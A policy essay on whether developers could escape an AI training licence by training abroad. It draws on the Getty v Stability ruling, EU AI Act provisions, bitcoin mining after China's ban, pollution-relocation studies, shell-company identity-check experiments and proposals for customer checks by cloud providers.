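Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures, came out in August 2022. Stability AI, an English company, had given two researchers from a university group in Munich remote access to a cluster of Amazon's computers outside the United Kingdom. The company, the researchers and the chips were probably in three different countries. Stability said it offered the cluster to support academic and non-profit research, so the case is better evidence of how the law applies to training abroad than of why developers do it.

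Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability in January 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs. Stability accepted that it had used at least some of them in training. It had downloaded the pictures to Amazon's storage service and then made temporary copies in the memory of the training chips. But because copyright is territorial, Getty had to show that the copying took place in the United Kingdom.

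Getty thought some of the training could have happened in Britain because some of Stability's staff worked there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, it was hard to work out what had happened where because Stability had trained the model in a complicated way and kept few records. Getty also failed to properly follow up new leads from Stability's documents. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on foreign cloud servers and that nobody had needed to download the datasets to Britain. Getty then dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions.

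In the High Court of Justice case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty conceded that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, which was enough to end the training claim. The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore never decided whether training on Getty's pictures would have been unlawful in Britain. She also declined to make a finding on where the training took place, since Stability had not asked for one.

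British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work, including an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty could still argue that the model's weights were such an article, and that Stability imported them when people in Britain downloaded them. Getty's barrister warned that companies could otherwise do the infringing work abroad and import the results.

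Smith accepted half of this argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can count as an import. But an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, at least for a moment, and she found that the weights never contained one, which Getty did not dispute. An expert witness had pointed out that one training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. Smith therefore held that Parliament could not have meant the import rule to cover the weights, even if the training had involved unlawful copying.

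Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, because some versions of the model could generate pictures with imitation Getty watermarks for users in Britain. That claim concerned the model's output in the British market, so where the model was trained did not matter. The win came late, as Stability had retired all the relevant versions by December 2025.

That month, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith let Getty appeal on the import claim but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She thought reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy". She also formally dismissed the training claim, but required the order to record that Getty had abandoned it, so nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on it. Getty was due to argue its appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal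 won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In late October, Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) put the Court of Appeal's decision in 2027.

For now, a developer can apparently copy protected works abroad to train a model and offer the model in Britain without being liable for the copying under British copyright law, as long as the model doesn't contain the works. It may still be liable in the country where it trained the model. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that Getty is suing Stability in California, alleging that the training took place in the United States. Stability's servers were subject to another country's copyright law, but a developer avoiding an AI licence could train in a country that doesn't require one.

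The case is closer to offshore AI training than either bitcoin mining or factory relocation, because it concerns an actual training run. The hardware didn't have to move, since Stability rented it where it was, and the company kept its British users. The dataset and weights were public, and the Munich university had announced on its website that the model was trained on Stability's servers. Getty also had access to Stability's documents and cross-examined its witnesses, but it still could not prove that any of the training took place in Britain. Hersey (2025), in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*, reported that each side had spent more than £7 million. A regulator might have stronger powers to demand records, but if its licence covered only training on domestic chips, it would also have to prove that the training took place in the country. A law could avoid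 this problem by making the developer prove where it trained.

A licensing law could also follow the British import rule by forbidding anyone to use or sell a model whose training would have needed a licence at home. Getty's claim failed because the statute concerns copies and the weights were not a copy. A ban that depended only on how a developer had trained the model would apply regardless of what the weights contained.

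It is not clear that British copyright law has driven developers abroad. The government concluded in 2026 that several stages of building a model probably infringe copyright if done in Britain without permission. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the major developers tend to train in other countries, some of which have more permissive rules. But most of the large American developers would have trained in the United States anyway, because their chips and staff are there.

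### Rules that disregard the place of training

The European Union tried to deal with offshore copying in the AI Act, which applies to models on the EU market wherever developers trained them. EU copyright law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

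Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, says this duty should apply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for the training took place, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. A company that trained a model in Texas and ignored European opt-outs could therefore breach the Act by releasing the model in France.

Copyright lawyers have objected that this applies EU law outside the EU. If a developer copies a European photograph in Texas, American law decides whether the copying was lawful, and the EU has no obvious authority to make the developer honor a European opt-out there. Defenders can reply that the Act only sets a condition for selling in the EU, as a safety standard does for foreign-made cars, and doesn't make the copying in Texas illegal.

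A more technical objection is harder to answer. Article 53 requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and a developer can argue that its policy doesn't have to cover copying in Texas if that law doesn't apply there. Only the recital clearly rules this out, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a preamble has no binding legal force of its own. A court could use the recital to interpret the article, but might decide that the recital goes further than the article. A licensing law could prevent this argument by putting the words about jurisdiction in the article itself.

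The duty is also weaker than copyright law. Under Recital 108, the EU's AI Office should check whether providers have met the duty, but not assess their training data work by work. The Act gives photographers no claim for damages against a provider that ignored their opt-outs, so they depend on the European Commission to act. Developers have still resisted it. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

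On 31 July 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Suno, an American service that generates songs, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, the court held that training in the United States did not excuse the company, because the effects occurred in the EU through a platform open to European users. But the court also found that the model retained copies of the songs, something Getty never alleged about its pictures. Suno has said it will appeal.

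A week earlier, the Delhi High Court had rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no jurisdiction over its training because its servers were abroad. The judges described storage on American servers as the "terminal link" in a chain that began with access to works in India and ended with answers to Indian users. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that they feared infringers would otherwise evade Indian law by moving that link overseas. ANI, the news agency that sued, won on jurisdiction but did not get an interim order against OpenAI, and the main case is still open.

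The German and Indian decisions suggest that judges may not let a company escape a law just because its servers are abroad. But both courts relied on what the services did for people in their own countries, and a developer that trained abroad and kept its model for internal research would have no such users. Judges are also usually more cautious about applying a law broadly when it carries criminal penalties or fines than when it settles a copyright dispute.

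### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses per second at a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer earns new coins. The machines' combined speed, called the hashrate, is easy to estimate from how often miners find an answer, but the network doesn't record where the machines are.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated miners' locations using data from mining pools, in which miners combine their work and share the rewards. Several pools reported how much of their hashrate came from internet addresses in each country. These pools accounted for only about a third of the world's hashrate, and the researchers assumed that miners in other pools were spread across the world in the same way.

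In May 2021 China's central government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the following weeks provincial authorities ordered miners to shut down. These are the Cambridge estimates of each country's share, rounded:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

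China's share of the world's hashrate fell to zero in July 2021, about two months after the announcement. China had about three quarters of the hashrate in September 2019 and had lost much of its lead before the crackdown, so the ban caused only part of the decline. But the world's hashrate dropped by 38% in June 2021 alone, so many machines did stop. The hashrate had recovered by around the end of the year, as miners installed their machines in other countries or bought new ones.

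The estimate of zero was wrong, or at least didn't last. The Cambridge researchers' next estimates, published in May 2022, showed China's share jumping to 22% in September 2021. Miners could hardly have reinstalled that much equipment in a month. The researchers thought it likely that many had kept working in secret, using foreign proxy servers that made their connections appear to come from other countries, and had become less careful over time.

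That explanation is probably only partly right. The total hashrate, which doesn't depend on where miners appear to be, fell in June by nearly as much as China's whole share before the ban. Most Chinese miners must have switched off for at least a few weeks, so some of the machines that reappeared in September had probably been idle rather than hidden. The Cambridge researchers had also warned that proxies were inflating the shares of Germany and Ireland, where they knew of few large mines.

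Covert mining has continued in China. Reuters, citing the mining-data service Hashrate Index, reported in November 2025 that the country had about 14% of the world's hashrate. A survey the Cambridge centre published earlier that year placed three quarters of the activity it covered in the United States, but it relied on companies willing to describe their operations, so it would have missed illegal mines in places like Sichuan.

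Moving an AI training run can be much easier than moving a cryptocurrency mine. Miners had to pack their machines, ship them and find a building with enough power. A developer that rents chips moves only data and code, which takes days, although it has to find a free cluster first. But miners could more easily scatter their equipment among many small sites, because each mining machine works on its own and needs only a modest internet connection, whereas AI chips normally have to work closely together.

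Electricity is a bitcoin miner's main running cost, so miners had good reason to seek cheap power even without a ban. AI developers have less to save by moving, because chips account for most of the cost of training and chip rents vary less between countries than power prices do. Miners also didn't need a home market, since a bitcoin mined in Kazakhstan is worth as much as one mined in Sichuan. A developer that wants to sell its model at home does need that market, so the closest parallel to a miner is a developer that trains for internal use or foreign customers.

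The ban was also harsher than a licence. A miner in China had to leave, close down or break the law, while a licensed developer could stay and meet the conditions. The exodus therefore indicates how fast computing can move under extreme pressure, but probably overstates how much would move in response to a licence with reasonable conditions.

Some governments soon regretted hosting the relocated miners. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and cut miners off from its national grid in early 2022, and its share of the hashrate fell. An AI developer that rents computing abroad also depends on a host government that may change its mind, as Malaysia's partly did after the first reports about Chinese tenants.

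### Polluting industries

Factories are harder to move than computers, but economists have measured how factories respond to regulation more carefully. Much of this research uses the US Clean Air Act. Since the 1970s the federal government has classified each county by whether its air meets national standards, and polluting plants in counties that fail face stricter rules. Researchers can compare these plants with plants in the same industries elsewhere and with plants in cleaner industries in the same counties, which helps separate the effect of regulation from local booms and slumps.

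Using this approach, Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000) that the stricter rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Michael Greenstone estimated in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) that the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in such industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. This figure isn't the national loss, because if a plant moved from a strict county to a lenient one, the comparison counts both the first county's loss and the second county's gain.

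The effects are smaller when firms have to leave the country. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that American multinationals affected by the Clean Air Act increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not expand disproportionately in developing countries, where one would expect them to go if they were looking for the weakest rules.

Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier offered an explanation for such modest results in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). For most industries, pollution control costs are a small share of total costs and have no visible effect on trade. The industries where these costs are highest, such as heavy manufacturing, also tend to be the hardest to move. Averages across all industries therefore hide the few that have both a strong reason to leave and the ability to.

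Battery recycling is one of those few. In 2008 the United States made its limit for lead in the air ten times stricter, and recyclers began sending more used car batteries to Mexico. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), by Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, compared births within two miles of Mexican recycling plants with births slightly farther away. It found that babies' health at birth had worsened near the plants, which means the regulation had moved part of the harm across the border.

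AI training has more in common with battery recycling than with the average factory. A developer can send its data to a cluster abroad and bring back the weights, much as a recycler can export old batteries and its customers can buy the recovered lead. Developers also choose a location afresh for each training run, so Becker and Henderson's result for new plants is more relevant than the behaviour of existing factories. Long leases weaken the comparison with new plants, because a developer that has paid for five years of chips in Texas will want to use them.

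Whether a licence would cost enough to matter depends mostly on how long it delays training. Paperwork costing $1 million would add less than 1% to the chip costs of a 10^26 FLOP run, and Ederington and colleagues would expect little movement from an increase that small. The three-month wait described earlier, with rented chips standing idle, would add nearly three quarters to those costs. Few of the factories in these studies faced a comparable increase.

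The Clean Air Act applies to a plant based on its location, so the factories that moved usually did so openly and legally, and they could keep their American customers if they could ship their goods back. The findings are therefore most relevant to an AI law that covers only training on domestic chips. They provide little evidence about a law that also covers a company's training abroad, because a developer would have to hide its training run to avoid that law, not just relocate it. Training runs are also harder to study than smelters, which are hard to hide and can be counted in official records, because there is no census of training runs.

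## Whether customer checks find the developer behind a rental

A regulator looking for unlicensed training runs abroad could ask data centres who rents their chips, but this helps only if the data centres know. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well cloud providers identify their customers, but researchers have twice tested firms that set up companies for clients. These firms have a similar duty to identify their customers.

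### The shell-company experiments

A shell company does no business of its own, but it can own assets, hold a bank account and sign a lease. Firms called corporate service providers sell them online for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to trace every company to its beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. In practice, tracing the owner depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks the buyer for identification.

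Around 2010 and 2011, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies asked customers for identity documents. Using 21 invented names, they sent 7,146 email inquiries to almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. Each email came from a supposed consultant who wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he had to send. The researchers randomly varied his nationality and other details so some customers looked riskier than others. In *Global Shell Games*, their account of the experiment, they describe posing as would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers.

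The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it demanded an authenticated copy of a photo ID, and as partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the results with those of a second round, which involved about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021:

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
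| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, with authenticated ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, with an ordinary copy of ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, with no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

About 30% of the firms that offered a company in the first round asked for no identification, compared with about 40% in the second. A customer had to approach an average of 11 firms to find one that didn't ask in the first round, and 10 in the second. This is weak evidence that checks got worse, because the researchers searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed in between. But there is no sign that checks improved, despite a decade of new rules on company ownership. Several governments had set up public registers of beneficial owners without checking the entries, and the British register included an obviously false entry for a Jesus Christ living in Heaven.

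Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries. In the first round, a customer needed more than 25 approaches to get an untraceable company in a tax haven, compared with about 12 in a developing country and about 10 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Most American firms never replied, but 274 of the 336 American offers required no identification. Findley and colleagues think that pressure from the FATF, and from the United States in particular, probably explains why the havens were stricter.

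Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Some of the emails mentioned the international rules, the penalties for breaking them or the importance of proper conduct. These reminders made little difference worldwide, though firms in tax havens did respond to them. In the same study, the FATF's grades for countries on the beneficial owner rule explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' compliance, and its grades on two related rules explained almost none. A wider index of financial regulation explained more in the 2022 comparison, accounting for 17% of the differences between jurisdictions. So laws have some effect on what firms do, but a government can't assume that firms carry out a check just because the law requires it.

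Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that firms became less likely to comply when the supposed customer offered to pay a premium. Firms also paid little attention to how risky a customer looked. Alongside the second round, the researchers made more than 13,000 approaches seeking corporate bank accounts. Nielson (2021) reports that banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk" in opening accounts, and attributes this to the standard scripts their staff follow.

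### What carries over to renting chips

Customer checks should work better for rentals of large clusters than for sales of shell companies. At two dollars per chip-hour, renting 2,400 H100s for a year costs about $42 million. A provider earning that much from a customer can afford to visit its offices and speak to its bank, and the contract lasts long enough to repeat the checks.

Few providers have 2,400 chips to spare, which gives a developer fewer chances to find a careless one. The firms in the first experiment had an 8.7% chance of asking for no identification. If each cloud provider had the same chance, a developer that could choose among 30 providers would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that didn't ask. With only ten providers, the chance would be 60%. The real rate for cloud providers is unknown, but whatever it is, having fewer providers would lower the developer's chance.

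However, a $42 million contract also gives the seller a strong reason not to ask questions. In the hard-drive case, the data centre's operator helped to hide the customer. Intermediaries can also deceive large sellers that have few customers. Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to buy nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a January commentary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

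Layers of subsidiaries cause the biggest difficulty. The invented consultants wanted to avoid showing identification, but a developer hiding behind a subsidiary can supply plenty of it. In the hard-drive case, a provider could have collected authenticated papers from the Malaysian company, which would have earned it full marks in the experiments, without discovering the developer in China. The experiments tested whether firms ask for documents, but not whether they notice that the person named in the documents is acting for someone else.

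The findings on risk also suggest giving cloud providers a fixed rule, such as refusing a large cluster to any customer that won't document its ultimate owner. If banks that have judged risk for decades hardly distinguish between risky and safe customers, a data centre's sales team probably won't either, and a fixed rule leaves less to its judgment. The American remote access rule similarly presumes that a chip seller knows of a restricted use if the data centre can't answer the seller's questions.

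Researchers could test these checks directly by asking data-centre operators for 300 servers under invented names. They would have to justify the deception. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) justifies the deception in its study of banks by appealing to the public good and the need to hold powerful organisations to account. Researchers would also have trouble staying undetected, since there are far fewer data-centre operators than company-formation firms and an order worth $42 million attracts attention.

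### Proposals for cloud providers

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would start bank-style checks at roughly the amount of computing used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. The checks would identify a customer's beneficial owners, who under the American definition include anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it.

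Providers would also report customers that fit a high-risk profile. Possible signs include unexplained funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, internet addresses in that country or large data transfers to it, and a request for much more computing than leading models need. The network signs are the most promising because they don't depend on the customer's paperwork. If a developer in Beijing rents through a Malaysian company, the internet address it sends commands from could still reveal its location. But it can route the commands through a third country, as Chinese bitcoin miners apparently did, and data carried on 60 hard drives in suitcases would not appear as a network transfer.

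The proposal was meant to avoid a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. In December 2023, Heim and Egan recommended similarly targeted controls in a comment to the US Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*.

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives providers a larger role. For both domestic and foreign customers, they would protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims and cut off those who break the rules. But the paper concedes that without access to a customer's code and data, providers can't determine what data it trained on or whether it carried out a particular safety test. A provider would therefore find it hard to tell whether a licensed developer was meeting the conditions of its license.

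More recent American proposals concentrate on China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) urged BIS to publish a rule on cloud computing and set out a framework for escalating its response. This proposal is probably the closest to the remote access rule that followed. In another report, *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, IAPS recommends banning remote access to controlled chips altogether. A ban would still depend on customer checks, since a provider has to know which customers to refuse. It would also give those customers more reason to hide.

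### The 2024 federal proposal and SB 1047

More than two years earlier, on 29 January 2024, BIS had proposed a rule that would have checked training runs as well as identities. American companies that rent out computing would have had to verify their customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The commerce secretary could have imposed prohibitions or conditions on particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, add that providers would have had to report transactions in which foreigners used American clouds to train large models that might enable malicious cyber activity.

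These reports to the government would have covered the training run itself, which an ownership check does not. But the proposal applied to American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian operator selling its own capacity would not have had to report.

The proposal was still not binding in June 2026, when CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers did not have to verify their customers or share the information with the government. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. Customer checks still have support in both parties. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that the Trump and Biden administrations have both proposed them for cloud providers.

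The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would probably lead to more checks. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that providers would need know-your-customer procedures to comply with it. But providers would again be checking the customer's nationality. The Senate text would not cover an unlicensed developer from Germany, for example. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, it covers access by the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, by entities located or headquartered in those countries, Macau or Hong Kong, and by anyone subject to those countries' jurisdiction.

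California's SB 1047 came closer to imposing the duty that a licensing law would need. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a model covered by the bill and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They would also have had to keep records and be able to shut down the customer's work. These duties would have applied to Californian and foreign customers alike. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Even if he had signed it, California would have had little power over an operator in Johor with no business in the state.

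### What a provider would need to enforce a licence

Return to the German company that rents 1,000 H100s from Selat Compute, the invented operator in Johor, and suppose that Germany requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. The American rule leads Selat to record that the company's ultimate parent is in Germany, and Selat need not ask anything else. To enforce the German licence, it would need several more facts:

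| Fact | Needed to check ownership | Needed to check a licence | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ultimately owns or controls the customer | Yes | Yes | The customer and, sometimes, company registers |
| Whether the customer is training a model | No | Yes | The customer and, in part, the provider |
| How much computing it uses at this provider | No | Yes | The provider |
| How much it uses at other providers | No | Yes | The other providers |
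| Whether it holds a licence | No | Yes | Its home regulator |

Selat can use its invoices to work out when to start asking customers questions. Running at full rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 H100s need about 58 days to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A customer who leases them for less time can't exceed the threshold without also using chips elsewhere. If the lease is longer, Selat has to find out whether the customer is training a model at all, and its network and power readings don't always show this.

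The licence itself is easier to check. The German regulator could publish a register of licence holders, their subsidiaries and the largest run each may carry out. New York and Illinois will publish lists of developers that have filed statements. Selat would search for the customer's name and refuse or report the lease if the name was missing.

But if the tenant is a new Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors, Selat has no reason to consult the German register, because Malaysia requires no licence. A licence check therefore has to include an ownership check, and fails if the ownership check fails.

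A developer can also divide the run among, say, eight providers, so that none of them sees the total. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Providers could instead report each large customer to a public authority, which would add up the totals for each ultimate owner. The authority would need a common identifier, such as a tax number, to match the reports, and the developer could prevent a match by using a different shell company for each lease. Eight shell companies at a few thousand dollars each would add well under 1% to the roughly $14 million that the chips would cost for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

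Banking regulators faced the same problem when customers split up their deposits, and American law made the splitting itself a crime. A licensing law could also make it a crime to split a training run to stay below a threshold. This wouldn't help Selat detect the splitting, but it would give the engineers in Germany who have to write the software to split the run a reason to refuse or to report their employer.

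A law would also have to specify what a provider must do once it identifies the developer. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, and each supplier followed its own policy on Chinese-owned customers. The case concerns access to finished models rather than chips, but a cloud provider that discovered an unlicensed German developer could also follow its own policy if no law required it to refuse.

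### Duties in the countries that host the chips

Germany couldn't order Selat to do any of this. It would need the Malaysian government to impose the duty and pass on the results. Malaysia's November 2026 advice to its data centres about seven blacklisted companies fell far short of that.

The international standards on money laundering don't require cloud providers to check their customers. Malaysia, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the EU countries all apply these standards, which are set by the FATF and cover banks, casinos, estate agents, lawyers and corporate service providers. The firm that sets up a tenant's company in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore should therefore identify the real owner, but the data centre that rents the company thousands of chips has no such duty unless national law imposes one.

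*Governing Through the Cloud* lists EU laws that already require European cloud providers to protect personal data and may require them to restrict terrorist content. The EU's AI Act, however, does not generally require data centres to check whether their tenants comply.

Germany could ask BIS for the customer records that chip suppliers collect under the remote access rule, but these are about ownership.

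Banking has a network for this kind of exchange. Egan and Heim describe the Egmont Group, through which 166 national financial intelligence units share information, and the FATF's public list of countries with weak safeguards, whose businesses then face closer scrutiny elsewhere. Nothing similar exists for computing power. Egan and Heim also mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, to sell leading American chips only to buyers that accept minimum standards. Such a rule could bring in operators whose governments had no interest in cooperating, but Washington would set the standards, so a European government could use the system to enforce its own licence only if the United States agreed.

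### Cost, privacy and lost business

Customer checks are expensive in finance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. But banks check millions of customers, and a computing threshold would require checks on very few. A customer renting 758 H100s, enough to put a data centre over the American threshold, pays about $13 million a year at two dollars per chip-hour. Even a $100,000 investigation would add less than 1% to the first year's bill. Large customers probably also have the ownership documents ready, because their banks ask for the same ones.

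How much privacy customers lose depends on how low the threshold is. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute noted that if a developer could split a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would cover a start-up that kept 100 H100s busy for about ten months. To connect split jobs, providers might also have to compare customers' payment details, login times and usage patterns, mostly those of people doing nothing wrong. Some members of the group replied that ordinary research uses so much less computing than frontier training that even a reduced threshold could still cover few customers.

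The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes customer checks across most of the AI industry. Its paper *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that such checks make sense only if the authorities can identify risky customers precisely, avoid collecting unnecessary information and follow up what they find. It recommends first trying alternatives such as heavier penalties and better-funded enforcement. Its main example is an AI company monitoring customers who do cybersecurity work, where risky activity is hard to tell from routine activity. Renting thousands of chips is much easier to recognise, and heavier penalties won't deter unlicensed training abroad if nobody can find it. But the point about follow-up applies to offshore rentals too, because a report from Johor achieves little if no regulator has the power to act on it.

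Checks may also send customers to providers that don't carry them out. A CNAS analysis (2023) advised against controlling cloud access for companies in China because it did not appear feasible and might backfire. Tang and Tran likewise warn that demand could move to non-American providers, or to American providers' data centres abroad. There is some evidence that customers avoid scrutiny this way. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

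This objection is strongest against a duty that covers only one country's providers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* accepts that many countries would need to adopt its scheme. The remote access rule reduces the problem for Chinese tenants because it applies to American-designed chips at any provider outside the United States. The history of shell companies is also somewhat encouraging. The FATF persuaded almost every country to adopt its rules, although many people in the 1990s had expected competition for mobile money to weaken financial regulation everywhere. The offshore centres that rich countries pressed hardest ended up stricter than those countries. Customers could still buy untraceable companies, but they had to ask more firms in the havens than elsewhere.

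Developers that own their chips would have no provider to check them. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme could eventually cover companies' internal computing, and *Governing Through the Cloud* says a developer should not escape the checks by declining to count itself as a customer. In both cases the developer would be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need audits or another outside source of information.

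For chips in Malaysia, that source could be the supplier. If the German company bought servers for its own hall in Johor, the supplier would need an American licence before shipping them, and the application should show who would use them. The purchase would therefore be more visible to the American government than a rental from Selat, whose chips are already in the building, but it would not be more visible to the German government.
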